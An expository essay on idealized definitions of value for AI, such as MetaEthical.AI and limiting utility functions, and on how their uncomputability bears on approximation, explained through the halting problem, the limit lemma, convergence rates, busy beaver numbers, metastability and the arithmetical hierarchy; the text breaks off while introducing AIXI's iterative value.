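# Approximating uncomputable definitions of value: convergence rates, degrees of uncomputability and the optimizer's curse

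## What are idealized value definitions, and why can some not be computed?

An idealized value definition specifies what is good, or what an agent should aim at, as the result of an ideal procedure, whether or not anyone could carry that procedure out. Moral philosophers have long offered such definitions. One defines the good as whatever a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of, and another defines a person's real interests as what she would want for herself after unlimited reflection. Researchers who think about how to give goals to very capable AI systems adopted the same approach because nobody knows how to write human values down as a formula, but somebody might manage to write down a procedure whose result would be that formula.

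Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article from an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, states the idea in its most general form. On this view, someone who asks "What is right?" is asking for the output of a certain logical function over possible states of the world. We would get this function by extrapolating our present way of deciding in directions such as "What if I knew more?"

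A definition like this can be exact even though no computer can evaluate it. People and machines, with their limited time and memory, then have to use approximations, and how useful an approximation is depends a good deal on why the exact answer can't be computed. Two proposed goals for an AI show how the reasons differ.

### A brain, its best explanation, and its rational values

June Ku wrote an unusually explicit definition of this kind, called MetaEthical.AI. She first released it as program code that would need unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The code uses these to derive a goal for AI. Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) outlines the definition in prose.

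The procedure starts by finding out what a given brain believes and wants. It looks for a decision algorithm, a formal description in terms of credences and preferences, that the brain implements. There must be a translation from brain states to decision states under which running the brain's physics forward and then translating the outcome always leads to the same decision event as translating first and then running the algorithm. Many algorithms could pass this test under some contrived translation, so Ku adds that the algorithm should greatly compress the brain's causal transition function (the rule that takes each brain state to the next), be probabilistically coherent and instrumentally rational, and explain as much of the brain as possible.

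The next stage derives the brain's rational values from the chosen algorithm. Ku wants the utility function the brain would arrive at if it made better decisions by its own higher-order standards, which are its standards for what to value and how to decide. She earlier tried to extract those standards and apply them directly, but came to think brains are too messy for that. The final version simulates all possible continuations of the agent and combines their utility functions. A continuation gets more weight if it is likely, if it does well by the agent's own standards, and if it remains recognizably the same agent, without drifting through noise, bias or mere association. A social welfare function then merges the results for all brains into one goal.

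Ku does not expect anyone to run this. A scaled-down AI would use heuristics and ordinary data about people to make its best guess. But she thinks it is important that the AI have an accurate concept of what its guesses approximate.

When a reader doubted that anyone knows how to compute all the functions in the code, Ku asked for an example. The only uncomputable part she knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, and she thought some finite approximation could replace it. She wrote that the rest "should be computable", though the computing resources required might be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

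Kolmogorov complexity probably enters through the compression demand in the first stage. This is an inference, since Ku does not use the term in her summary. But an object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, which is the limit of how far anyone can compress it, and in the same exchange Ku says she wants "parsimonious" explanations of the brain. If the inference is right, the uncomputable step is in the first stage of the construction, where the procedure determines which beliefs and desires a brain has, and everything about rational values inherits the uncomputability.

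Her remark is a programmer's informed report, and she presents it as one. About 42% of the procedures had an automated test at the time, mostly the easier ones, and she notes that code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on current machines. Her claim about "the rest" also assumes certain bounds. The second stage ranges over all possible continuations of an agent, and both stages use its responses to all possible inputs. If the models have finitely many states and the continuations have bounded length, a program can in principle work through all of them. Without such bounds, a sum over infinitely many continuations could easily be a second uncomputable step.

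### A target at the end of a sequence

The other proposal leaves the content of the procedure almost entirely unspecified. *Updating Utility Functions*, by Joar Skalse and Justin Shovelain, starts from a puzzle about reference. A person can talk about "human values" and mean something by it without being able to define them, give a method for finding them, or even reliably recognize them in a list of candidate utility functions. Skalse and Shovelain want an AI's goal to refer to its object in a similarly indirect way.

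One such definition uses a process P that produces a sequence of utility functions U₁, U₂, U₃, …. In one example, P works in episodes. Each episode runs several human brain emulations for some number of subjective years. The emulations try to work out what human preferences are, and can talk to each other and consult a copy of the internet. At the end, they pass their best guess and a set of notes to the next episode, which continues from there. If the sequence has a limit, U∞, the AI's goal is to maximize U∞.

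Nobody needs to run P, because it only has to define U∞. The AI can learn about U∞ by any method, and in the meantime it should keep its options open and act in ways that are good according to most of the candidates that remain plausible. Skalse and Shovelain expect such an AI to seek information about its goal, but not at the goal's expense. For example, it would have no reason to run an unethical experiment to learn that the experiment was unethical. They grant that an AI would need good methods for handling logical uncertainty (uncertainty about the results of unfinished calculations), and that someone still has to supply a P that converges to the right limit. A commenter on the post replied that the hardest part of the problem is now within P. That seems fair, and Skalse and Shovelain more or less concede it in their list of issues.

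### Too slow, uncomputable, or not defined at all

Both proposals are impractical, but the word covers several different situations.

A procedure may take too long to run. In chess, for example, the rules allow only finitely many games, so a program could in principle find the best move by working through them all, but no physical machine will ever do so. Most of MetaEthical.AI has the same problem if Ku is right, and so does each single episode of P. Better hardware and algorithms help. Shortcuts do too, because an answer defined by a slow procedure need not be found by running it.

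Uncomputability is a worse problem than slowness. A function is computable if some program can calculate it for every input to any requested precision, halting each time. For an uncomputable function, no such program exists, however much time and memory are allowed. The phrase "unlimited computation" is therefore ambiguous. If it means that a computer can take any finite number of steps before it answers, then slowness is no longer a problem, but Kolmogorov complexity is still uncomputable. Ku's definition needs either something stronger than such a computer or the finite replacement she suggests.

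Other definitions fail to pick out a single utility function. Suppose each generation of emulations in P rejects its predecessors' theory of value and returns to that of its grandparents. The sequence then has no limit, so U∞ does not exist and cannot be computed. Skalse and Shovelain describe another way a definition can fail. If P may request new facts from outside, such as the results of a survey, the limit can depend on when someone runs the survey and on what the AI does to its respondents, so it is unclear which utility function "U∞" refers to.

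Ku's first version had a gap of this sort too. A reader of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* pointed out that her social welfare function ranked outcomes without assigning them numbers. A ranking alone doesn't determine whether a middling outcome is better or worse than an even chance of the best and the worst. Ku agreed and proposed to rank lotteries over outcomes instead. The same reader noted that merging two outcomes that everybody regards as the same changes the compromise between brains. Ku replied that for now she takes the division of the world into outcomes as given. More computing power would solve neither problem, because someone has to amend the definition before there is anything to compute.

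Slowness and missing definitions are familiar troubles, and most people have met both. Uncomputability is less familiar and needs some theory.

### The halting problem

A program is a finite sequence of instructions. When run on an input, it either halts after finitely many steps or runs forever. The halting problem is to find a single method that determines, for every program and every input, which will happen. No such method exists. The proof is only a few lines long and goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

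Suppose there were a program H that, given the text of any program p and an input x, always halted and correctly output "halts" or "runs forever" for p on x. Then we could write another program, D, that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out what p does when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D halts. Now suppose we run D on its own text. If D halts, H must have output "halts", so D loops forever. If D runs forever, H must have output "runs forever", so D halts. Both cases are contradictions, so H cannot exist. The problem is no easier for programs without input, because we can always write the input into the program.

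This makes it easy to define a value that no program can compute in general. Suppose there are two options and a program p that takes no input.

- Option A is worth 1/2.
- Option B is worth 1 if p never halts, and 0 if p halts.

The better option is B if p runs forever and A if it halts. A chooser who could always tell which option is better could solve the halting problem.

The program p can test a real mathematical question, so this example is less contrived than it may look. Suppose p goes through the even numbers above 2 in order, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Then B is worth 1 if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

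For any single p, the value of B is either 0 or 1, so some one-line program prints it, but no program takes p as input and gets the value right every time. Uncomputability in this sense is a property of a general rule that covers infinitely many cases. Similarly, some program prints the Kolmogorov complexity of one particular brain, but nobody has a general way to tell which program that is. A designer who wants a definition that works for whatever brain or world the AI faces needs the general rule, because knowing that one of the candidate answers is correct doesn't identify which one.

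A bounded system can still estimate the value of B. It runs p and guesses that B is worth 1 until p halts, then changes the guess to 0 permanently. Whatever p is, the guess is wrong for at most a finite time. If p halts at step one million, a system that chooses by the guess prefers B for a million steps and A from then on. If p runs forever, the system prefers B from the start and is always right. But seeing that p is still running doesn't show whether the guess is right or will be corrected later, and no program can calculate, for every p, a step by which the guess is sure to be correct.

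### Guesses that move in one direction

A function is upper semicomputable if a program can produce guesses that only fall toward its true value, and lower semicomputable if a program can produce guesses that only rise toward it. If we had both programs for the same function, we could compute it to any precision by running them side by side until the gap between their guesses was small enough. For B we have only the falling guesses, which start at 1.

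Kolmogorov complexity behaves the same way. To estimate it for an object, we start with the length of a program that contains the object in full and prints it. We then run all other programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, adding new ones as we go. Whenever a program shorter than the current estimate prints the object and halts, we lower the estimate to that program's length. Because lengths are whole numbers, the estimate can fall only finitely many times, and it eventually reaches the true value. But at any moment some shorter programs will probably still be running, and whether one of them will eventually halt with the right output is a halting question.

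No other method can compute Kolmogorov complexity either. Suppose a program did. Then we could use it inside another program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds n bits. Writing down n takes only about log n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits. But it prints a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

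So if compression enters Ku's definition in the way suggested above, her first stage resembles option B. The simplest explanation of a brain found so far is kept until a program that is still running halts and gives a simpler one. If that happens, the reading of what the person believes and wants changes, along with the estimate of a number.

### Convergence without a deadline

For some values, successive guesses can both rise and fall. For example, an option might gain 1 if program q halts and lose 1 if program p halts. The guess starts at 0, rises by 1 if q is found to halt, and falls by 1 if p is found to halt, in either order. No program can produce guesses that move in only one direction for every p and q, but these guesses settle after at most two changes.

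The general notion that covers all these cases is limit-computability. A function f is limit-computable if there is a program g that takes an input x and a stage number s, halts every time with a guess g(x, s), and for which, at every x,

g(x, s) → f(x) as s → ∞.

Limit computability does not require any way to tell when the guesses become accurate, whereas a computable function can be calculated to any chosen precision. All semicomputable functions are limit-computable, with guesses that only increase or only decrease.

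The Skalse and Shovelain target fits this definition nearly word for word, with Uₛ(x) as the guess about the value of outcome x after s episodes. This requires that the limit exist for each outcome and that the emulations produce functions a program can evaluate, though in principle they could produce another uncomputable definition. A commenter on their post worried that an AI might be paralyzed if it cannot tell from the current Uₛ roughly where the limit lies, since "in principle U∞ could be anything", and wondered whether something like a Cauchy criterion would help. A sequence of numbers meets the Cauchy criterion if, for every tolerance, there is a stage after which no two guesses differ by more than that tolerance. Every convergent sequence of numbers, including the guesses for option B, already meets it, so to answer the worry, the AI would have to know the stage for a given tolerance.

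A halting oracle would let us recognize when a guess is close enough to f(x). In computability theory, an oracle is an imagined device that answers some uncomputable question in one step, and a halting oracle answers whether any given program halts. Suppose we want f(x) to within 0.01. At stage s, we write a program that searches the later guesses for one that differs from the current guess, g(x, s), by more than 0.01, and that halts if it finds one. We then ask the oracle whether this program halts. If it does, we move to the next stage and repeat. Because the guesses converge to f(x), the oracle will eventually answer no, and the guess at that stage is within 0.01 of f(x).

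Conversely, any function that a program can compute with a halting oracle is limit-computable. To approximate it, we can replace the oracle with the guess that a program runs forever unless it has halted within s steps. A calculation that halts consults the oracle only finitely many times, so all the guesses it relies on are correct once s is large enough. The limit-computable functions are therefore exactly those that a computer with a halting oracle could compute.

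### Counting quantifiers

Programs that can consult a halting oracle have a halting problem of their own, and the same proof about H and D shows that none of them can solve it. For every oracle there is likewise a harder question, and the arithmetical hierarchy orders such questions by the form of the sentence needed to state them.

"Program p halts" means that there exists a step at which p stops, so it needs only one "there exists" in front of something a computer can check. "Program p never halts" needs one "for all", because it means that for all steps, p is still running. "Program p halts on every input" needs two alternating quantifiers, because it means that for all inputs there exists a step at which p stops. Each further alternation makes it possible to express questions that no sentence with fewer alternations can express.

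Limit-computable yes-or-no questions form the level of this order called Delta-2. Suppose the guesses are 0 or 1 and eventually settle on the true answer. Then the answer is yes exactly when there exists a stage such that for all later stages the guess is 1. It is also yes exactly when for all stages there exists a later one at which the guess is 1. So we can state the question with two quantifiers in either order, and Delta-2 consists of the questions for which that is possible. The question "Does program p halt on every input?" is not in Delta-2. An option worth 1 if p halts on every input and 0 otherwise has a definite value for each p, but no program produces guesses that settle on the right value for every p.

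Whether a sequence of guesses settles at all is also a question of this harder sort. Skalse and Shovelain ask for a process P "such that we are sure that P has a well-defined limit". Even in the simplest case, where every guess is 0 or 1, the claim that the guesses settle has the form "there exists a stage such that for all later stages the guess stays the same". The second formulation above cannot be used here, because it assumed that the guesses settle. No general method can check the claim for every process, even with a halting oracle. Anyone who proposes a particular P has to use what they know about how it works to prove that it converges. If P consists of people arguing about ethics, it is hard to see what such a proof would start from.

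## What does a system know at a given moment if its value estimates converge at no computable rate?

Suppose somebody does have such a proof, so a system's estimates are sure to converge to the value its designers defined. At any stage, the system has its current estimate and a record of the earlier ones. It also knows that, for any desired accuracy, all estimates from some stage onward will be at least that accurate. It still needs to find out whether it has reached that stage.

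### Trial and error

Two papers in the same 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* opened up this subject. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, counted a problem as solved in the limit if an algorithm produces an endless sequence of guesses which, after some finite point, are all correct and all the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, reached the same idea by loosening the notion of a decision procedure, which ordinarily answers "yes" or "no" only once. He let the machine change its answer any finite number of times and did not require anyone to be able to tell when it had finished. He called such questions decidable by "empirical" means. Someone who always believes the latest answer makes only finitely many mistakes, but can never be sure of having made the last one.

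Putnam also showed that trial and error can answer exactly the yes-or-no questions at level Delta-2, which are those we can state with two quantifiers in either order. Textbooks call this the limit lemma, and *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models* (Goldfarb, 2025) credits it to the logician Joseph Shoenfield. In its full form, the lemma equates being limit-computable with being computable with a halting oracle and, for yes-or-no questions, with being in Delta-2. We already have most of the proof. A halting oracle can detect when guesses have settled, a program can replace the oracle with guesses that are eventually right, and two quantifiers in either order are enough to describe the answer the guesses settle on. The remaining step is to show that any question we can state with two quantifiers in either order can be answered by guesses that eventually settle on the right answer.

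Putnam's argument for that step, slightly simplified, goes as follows. If we can state a question both ways, then the answer is yes exactly when some number passes every check in an endless series, and no exactly when some number passes every check in a second endless series. A program can carry out each check. We list the candidates in order: 0 as a reason for yes, 0 as a reason for no, 1 as a reason for yes, and so on. At stage s we guess the answer supported by the first candidate on the list that passes the first s checks in its series. Only the right answer has a candidate that passes every check, so the earliest such candidate supports the right answer. Each of the finitely many candidates before it fails at some stage, and once they have all failed, the guess is right and stays right.

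*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares such a program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a preliminary answer.

### No program supplies the deadline

Let g(x, s) be the guess at f(x) at stage s, as before. A convergence rate is a function m such that from stage m(x, ε) onward, every guess is within ε of f(x). Such a function exists whenever the guesses converge. If a program could compute m, we could compute f(x) to within ε by calculating m(x, ε) and running the guesses up to that stage. So if f is uncomputable, no computable sequence of guesses converging to f has a computable rate.

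Overestimating the required stage doesn't help, because a later stage would also be late enough and the same argument would apply. Suppose f takes whole-number values and a formula sets the deadline t(x), such as ten to the power of the length of x. Then g(x, t(x)) is wrong for infinitely many inputs x. If it were wrong for only finitely many, we could correct those with a table and would again have a program for f.

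Instead of a fixed deadline, a system could also use a stopping rule, a program that examines x, the guesses so far and anything else it can calculate, and may at some stage stop and output the current guess as final. If the rule always stopped and the guess it output was always final, f would be computable. So if f is uncomputable, every stopping rule fails on some inputs, either by stopping too early or by never stopping.

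Option B from the previous section is worth 1 if program p never halts and 0 if it does. For any given stopping rule, we can build a p on which the rule fails. A standard construction gives p a copy of its own text, which p uses to simulate the rule's behavior on p while the guess stays at 1. The program halts as soon as the simulated rule declares 1 final. If the rule ever declares this, p halts shortly afterward and B is worth 0. If it never does, p runs forever, and the guess was right from the start but the rule never confirms it.

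A designer can at least choose how the rule fails. A rule that waits for p to halt is never wrong, but it gives no answer for programs that run forever. A rule that answers "never halts" if p is still running after a million steps always gives an answer, but it is sometimes wrong. Adding a search for proofs that p never halts would let the first rule settle many of the programs that run forever, though some would still remain unsettled.

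Goldfarb distinguishes a modulus, a stage after which the guesses never change, from a "seeming" modulus, a stage after which they have not changed yet. A system can always test for a seeming modulus by checking the guesses so far. A real modulus passes this test at every later time, while a false one eventually fails it and never passes again. The earliest seeming modulus is therefore itself a guess that converges to the earliest real one, and the system has the same problem knowing when that guess has stopped changing.

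Estimates can converge at no computable rate even when their limit is computable. Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner (2007), in *Local stability of ergodic averages*, describe a computable sequence that converges to 0 in this way. A program inspects numbered Turing machines, returning to each one again and again. When it first finds that machine n has halted, it outputs 1/n, and otherwise it outputs 0. Each machine causes at most one nonzero output, so the outputs converge to 0. But a computable rate would let us calculate a step after which 1/n could no longer appear. By checking the outputs up to that step, we could decide whether machine n ever halts, which no program can do for every n. We could replace this sequence with 0, 0, 0, …, but a system that has to follow one particular process, like the episodes of debating emulations that Skalse and Shovelain describe, might not have that option.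 Its process could converge at no computable rate even if a program could evaluate the utility function at the end of it.

By contrast, a sequence of computable numbers that never increases and converges to 0 has a computable rate of convergence, however slowly it converges, because we can compute its terms until one drops below ε and know that all later terms will stay below ε. Avigad and colleagues conclude that whether a rate is computable depends on how predictable the convergence is rather than how fast it is.

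### Every single question has a waiting time

These results, like uncomputability itself, concern only general rules. For any one yes-or-no question, the guesses settle at some finite stage, perhaps stage 4,000,000, so a sufficient waiting time exists. But no single program can find a sufficient waiting time for every question.

Leike and Hutter encounter this when they classify AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. If the agent's lifetime is a fixed, finite number of steps, its best policy is a finite table. Some program can print any finite table, so calling the policy "computable" means very little. They therefore study the function that takes a lifetime as input and returns a policy.

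A system can still know the answer to a particular question. If someone proves Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, we will know that the guess "the program searching for a counterexample will never halt" is final. The theorem about stopping rules doesn't imply that any particular question must remain open.

A theory about infinite families of questions matters to a real system even though the system will face only finitely many. Each question it faces has a waiting time, and the longest of these is long enough for all of them. But nobody can work out that time from the questions, and it can be very large.

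The busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, makes this precise. In the version used here, BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting program of at most n bits takes when run without input. Only finitely many programs are that short, so the maximum exists. After BB(n) steps, the guess "it never halts" is correct for every program of up to n bits that is still running.

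BB eventually outgrows every computable function. Let t be any computable function, and consider a program that calculates t(n), counts up to that number, and then halts. The program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions and about log n bits for n. For large n the total is less than n, so BB(n) is at least the program's running time. The program runs for more than t(n) steps, so BB(n) > t(n).

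Radó's own version measures size by the number of states of a simple two-symbol Turing machine. The longest finite runs for machines with one, two, three and four states take 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. The five-state record is 47,176,870 steps, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that no five-state machine that halts runs longer. Enthusiasts have found a six-state machine whose full instructions fit on a single line, but which halts only after more steps than a tower of fifteen tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on).

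These are worst cases, and the questions that matter to a particular system may settle much sooner. But the system can know this only if it has a reason specific to those questions, and it isn't enough that they are short or few in number.

### One uncomputable number

Some definitions of value give a single number, such as the total welfare of one particular possible history. Since there is only one number to compute, rather than an answer to each of many questions, "uncomputable" can only mean that no single program can approximate the number to whatever precision is requested.

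In 1949 Ernst Specker constructed the first computable sequence of fractions that only rises, never passes a fixed bound, and converges to an uncomputable number. One way to build such a sequence is to number all programs without input 1, 2, 3, …, start with an estimate of 0, run the programs in parallel, and add 2⁻ⁱ to the estimate whenever program i halts. The estimates only rise and never exceed 1, so they converge to some number r. Suppose a program could compute r to any precision. To find out whether program i halts, we would run the estimates until one of them was less than 2⁻ⁱ below r. If program i had not halted by then, it never would, because its halting would raise the estimate by 2⁻ⁱ and carry it past r. That would solve the halting problem, so r is uncomputable and the estimates have no computable rate of convergence.

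Gregory Chaitin's number Omega is related to r. It is the probability that a program halts if we toss a coin to choose each bit in turn, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. We can approximate Omega from below by adding 2⁻ᵏ to an estimate whenever a program of k bits halts. Omega's first n binary digits are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. We wait until the estimate reaches the number those digits represent, and any of these programs still running then will run forever.

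But some very short program prints Omega correctly to two decimal places, just as for any single yes-or-no question there is a program that prints the right answer. If a system needs its one number only to within 0.01, uncomputability doesn't rule out a program that supplies it, though it may still be hard to find out which two decimals are right. That tolerance doesn't help with option B, where the guess is either exactly right or off by 1, and no single program can determine which for every p.

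Numbers like these also appear in the long-run behavior of simple systems. Take a rule that moves each point of the interval from 0 to 1 to another point in the interval and preserves total length. Apply the rule repeatedly, and record the fraction of time each starting point has spent in some region A. The mean ergodic theorem guarantees that these averages converge, as functions of the starting point. Avigad and colleagues built a computable rule for which the limit is uncomputable. They cut the interval into infinitely many pieces, let A be the left half of each, and rotated piece i by an amount that depends on Turing machine i. If the machine never halts, the rotation is zero, and every point stays in the half where it started. If the machine halts, the rotation is positive, though tiny if the machine runs for a long time, and every point in the piece spends half its time on each side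 in the long run. We can approximate the rotation by running the machine for a limited time, because halting later would change the rotation very little. But any positive rotation, however small, changes the long-run average from 0 or 1 to 1/2.

An idealized value definition that asked for average well-being over an endless future would have roughly this form. Whether estimates of it had a computable rate would depend on how the world moves much more than on ethics. The paper also shows that a program can compute a rate if the system is ergodic, meaning that its motion does not keep it confined to one of several separate parts. The long-run average then equals the average over the whole space. More generally, a program can compute a rate from the rule, the recorded quantity and one additional number, which measures the size of the limit. In the bad example, that number is the only one of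 the three inputs that is uncomputable.

### Bounds, and limits on revision

A system without a rate may still have a weaker guarantee, and the easiest kind to use is a one-sided bound. If the guesses can only fall, each one is a permanent upper bound. Take a million-bit description of a brain, of the kind Ku's first stage might have to compress. If a program of 700,000 bits has printed it, its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 700,000, but could still be 699,999 or 3,000. Sometimes the bound carries no information. The guess for option B stays at 1 until p halts, and the value of B could never exceed 1 anyway. If guesses can move both ways, as with the earlier option that gains 1 when one program halts and loses 1 when another does, a guess alone is not a bound in either direction.

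The next guarantee is a known limit on the number of revisions. Putnam called a question k-trial if some program answers it by trial and error with at most k changes of answer, whatever the input. He proved that a question is k-trial for some k exactly when we can build it from halting questions using "and", "or" and "not". With at most two revisions, for example, the final answer is yes in exactly three cases: there are two revisions and the second is to yes, there is one and it is to yes, or there are none and the first guess is yes. Whether at least one revision occurs, or at least two, is a halting question, because we can write a program that halts once it has found that many.

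Yuri Ershov later extended this into a hierarchy of limit-computable questions, ranked by how many revisions they need. One level allows the bound on revisions to depend on the input, provided a program can calculate it. For example, the first guess at the Kolmogorov complexity of an n-bit string is about n, and each revision lowers the guess by at least one bit, so there can be at most about n revisions. Higher levels include questions for which no program can calculate any such bound.

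If a system has seen as many revisions as the limit allows, it can know that its current guess is final. Otherwise, it can't tell from the limit when the next revision might come. If it knew exactly how many times its guess at the complexity of the million-bit brain description will fall, it could wait for the last fall and stop. The limit keeps that count to at most about a million, so the missing information takes only about 20 bits to write down. No program can compute the count for every string, since otherwise Kolmogorov complexity would be computable.

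Estimates that are real numbers may change infinitely often by smaller and smaller amounts, so for these we have to count only the larger changes. Kohlenbach and Safarik (2013), in *Fluctuations, effective learnability and metastability in analysis*, rank what one can know about such a sequence. A computable convergence rate is best, followed by a computable bound on the number of fluctuations larger than a given tolerance. A sequence that only rises and stays between 0 and 1 always has such a bound, because it can rise by 0.01 or more at most a hundred times. Specker's sequence is of this kind, so a system watching it knows in advance that there will be at most a hundred such rises, but it has no general way to calculate, for each tolerance, when the last rise of that size is over.

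A limit on how often a learner must change its mind about when the sequence becomes stable is somewhat weaker than a limit on fluctuations. The learner names a stage, and if the sequence later moves by more than the tolerance, the learner names another. The new stage can lie far in the future, and the sequence may swing back and forth any number of times before reaching it. Kohlenbach and Safarik construct a sequence that has a computable limit on changes of mind but none on fluctuations. The weakest property in their ranking is metastability, which every computable convergent sequence of numbers has.

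### Stable stretches

A sequence is metastable if, for any tolerance and any length we choose, it contains a stretch of that length on which it varies by less than the tolerance. The length may depend on where the stretch begins. For example, the stretch could run from stage n to stage 2n, or from n to 2ⁿ.

If a sequence of guesses never falls and stays between 0 and 1, we can work out how far we have to look to find an interval on which the guesses differ by less than a given tolerance ε. We divide the stages into consecutive intervals of any lengths, each beginning where the previous one ended, and take the first ⌊1/ε⌋ + 1 of them, where ⌊1/ε⌋ is 1/ε rounded down. If the sequence rose by at least ε on every one, it would rise by at least ε(⌊1/ε⌋ + 1) in total, which is more than 1 because ⌊1/ε⌋ + 1 is more than 1/ε. A sequence that stays between 0 and 1 can't rise that much, so it rises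 by less than ε on at least one of these intervals. Since it never falls, any two guesses within that interval also differ by less than ε.

With a tolerance of 0.01, we need 101 intervals. If they run from stage 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8 and so on, one of them is stable and begins no later than stage 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If each interval runs from n to 2ⁿ, the same argument gives a bound that is a tower of about a hundred twos. Both bounds are enormous, but unlike the busy beaver numbers they come from a formula, and they are the same for every rising sequence between 0 and 1, including Specker's.

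Avigad and colleagues proved something similar for the long-run averages described above, which can both rise and fall. They bound the stage by which a stable stretch must begin. The bound depends only on the length of the stretch and on the size of the recorded quantity relative to the tolerance. Because it doesn't depend on the rule of motion, it holds even for the rule they built to have an uncomputable limit.

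A computable guarantee like this can exist without a computable rate, even though a sequence is stable on stretches of every kind exactly when it converges. The proof that such stability implies convergence is indirect. If the sequence did not converge, then for some tolerance there would be a change larger than the tolerance after every stage n. We could then choose stretches that each ran from n far enough to include such a change, and none of them would be stable. This argument shows that a permanently stable stage exists, but it gives no way to calculate one.

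Metastability is of some use in planning. A rising estimate that stays between 0 and 1 can increase by 0.01 or more in at most 100 non-overlapping intervals. So if a system fixes 10,000 consecutive intervals in advance and picks one at random, there is at least a 99% chance that its estimate will rise by less than 0.01 during that interval. This lets a system schedule a task for a time when its estimate of value will probably hold steady, provided it can wait for that interval.

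The estimate may still hold steady at a badly wrong value. Tao (2007), in *Soft analysis, hard analysis and the finite convergence principle*, considers a sequence that is 0 until stage M and then jumps up. Suppose it jumps to 1 and stays there. Everything above applies to this sequence, because it never decreases and stays between 0 and 1. It is stable until stage M, but all that time its distance from the limit is 1, the largest possible. Until then it also matches the sequence that is 0 forever, whose first guess was already correct. Waiting longer doesn't help to tell them apart, because however long a stable stretch a system requires as evidence, some sequence jumps just after it.

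## What is left when a value definition cannot even be approached in the limit?

So far the estimates have always converged, even if nobody could say when. For some definitions of value, including a few that sound ordinary, no computable sequence of guesses converges to the right answer in every case. Leike and Hutter would discard such definitions, because they require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit-computable. Otherwise, they argue, it "would be useless to guide practical research". This is a reasonable rule for choosing research targets, but "useless" is a little strong, since a system whose target isn't limit-computable still gets some guarantees.

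### How a definition climbs the hierarchy

To set aside other difficulties, suppose a program w produces a history year by year and marks each year as good or bad. Anyone can find out whether year 5,000 is good by running w for long enough. The following questions are hard because they concern an entire, endless history.

"Good years keep coming forever" means that for every year there exists a later year that is good. Questions of this form, with a "for all" followed by a "there exists", make up the level Pi-2. Suppose w runs a program p on the inputs 0, 1, 2, … in turn, one step per year, and a year is good if and only if p has just halted on the current input. Good years then keep coming forever exactly when p halts on every input. We already know that no program's guesses about whether p halts on every input settle on the right answer for every p.

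"From some year on, every year is good" reverses the quantifiers. It means that there exists a year such that all later years are good, so the question is at level Sigma-2. If we swap the labels "good" and "bad", the question becomes whether good years eventually stop coming, so it is exactly as hard as the previous question.

When we read off a level this way, we count only changes from one kind of quantifier to the other. Neighboring quantifiers of the same kind merge into one, and a search with a known end, such as "at some time in the next century", doesn't count.

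Adding a default answer can also move a definition up the arithmetical hierarchy, though less obviously. If the emulations in Skalse and Shovelain's process never stop reversing each other's verdicts, there is no limit. An obvious repair is to take whatever verdict they settle on, or "no" if they never settle. The repaired definition always has an answer, but that answer is "yes" exactly when all verdicts after some episode are "yes", which is a Sigma-2 condition. Suppose the emulations normally return "yes", but return "no" once each time program p has halted on another input. If p halts on every input, the verdicts never settle and the default applies. Otherwise they settle on "yes". Guesses that converged to the right answer would therefore also converge on whether p halts on every input. If the default is "yes", exchanging "yes" and "no" throughout gives the same difficulty at Pi-2. A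 separate default, such as "leave things as they are", doesn't avoid the difficulty either.

If reflection always settles, the default never applies, and the system's guesses converge if it always uses the latest verdict. Adding the default makes the definition harder to approximate because the system must also identify the cases where reflection doesn't settle.

A definition can also idealize in two directions at once. Let g(m, n) be a person's verdict after she has learned m facts and reflected on them for n years. We might first ask what she would settle on with m facts and unlimited reflection, and then what those settled verdicts approach as she learns more and more:

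f = lim (m → ∞) lim (n → ∞) g(m, n).

By the limit lemma, a computer with a halting oracle can compute each inner limit. So f is limit-computable for that computer, though perhaps not for an ordinary one. This is the level Delta-3, which consists of the yes-or-no questions that we can state with three alternating quantifiers in two ways, one starting with "there exists" and the other with "for all".

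Whether p halts on every input can itself be written as a limit of limits. Let g(m, n) be 1 if p halts on all inputs from 0 to m within n total steps, and 0 otherwise. As n grows, g(m, n) settles on 1 if p halts on all those inputs, and stays at 0 otherwise. As m grows, these settled values stay at 1 if p halts on every input, and otherwise reach 0 and remain there.

In this example, we cannot avoid the double limit by letting m and n grow together. No program can finish n + 1 inputs in n steps, so g(n, n) is always 0, even if p halts on every input. Letting m grow more slowly than n does not fix this, because for any fixed computable schedule, some p halts on every input but is too slow for that schedule.

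A computable convergence rate for the inner limit would let us merge the two limits into one, because for each m we could wait until the inner guess was within 1/m of its limit. A further limit adds a level only when the process inside it has no such rate. Three nested limits can reach Delta-4, and so on. *Computability of extender sets in multidimensional subshifts* (2024) likewise describes the hierarchy for real numbers by counting the alternating limit operations needed to reach a number from computable ones.

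### Rewards in worlds that end

A double limit of this kind occurs in the theory of AIXI, the idealized agent from the previous section. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) classify Hutter's original value function for AIXI, which they call the iterative value.

An environment here is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, based on what the agent has done so far. A program must be able to approximate these probabilities from below. They may add up to less than 1, and we can think of the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends.

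To find the iterative value, we choose a horizon m. For each possible sequence of observations and rewards up to step m, we multiply the total discounted reward by the probability of the whole sequence. We add up these products, assuming the best action at each step, and then let m go to infinity.

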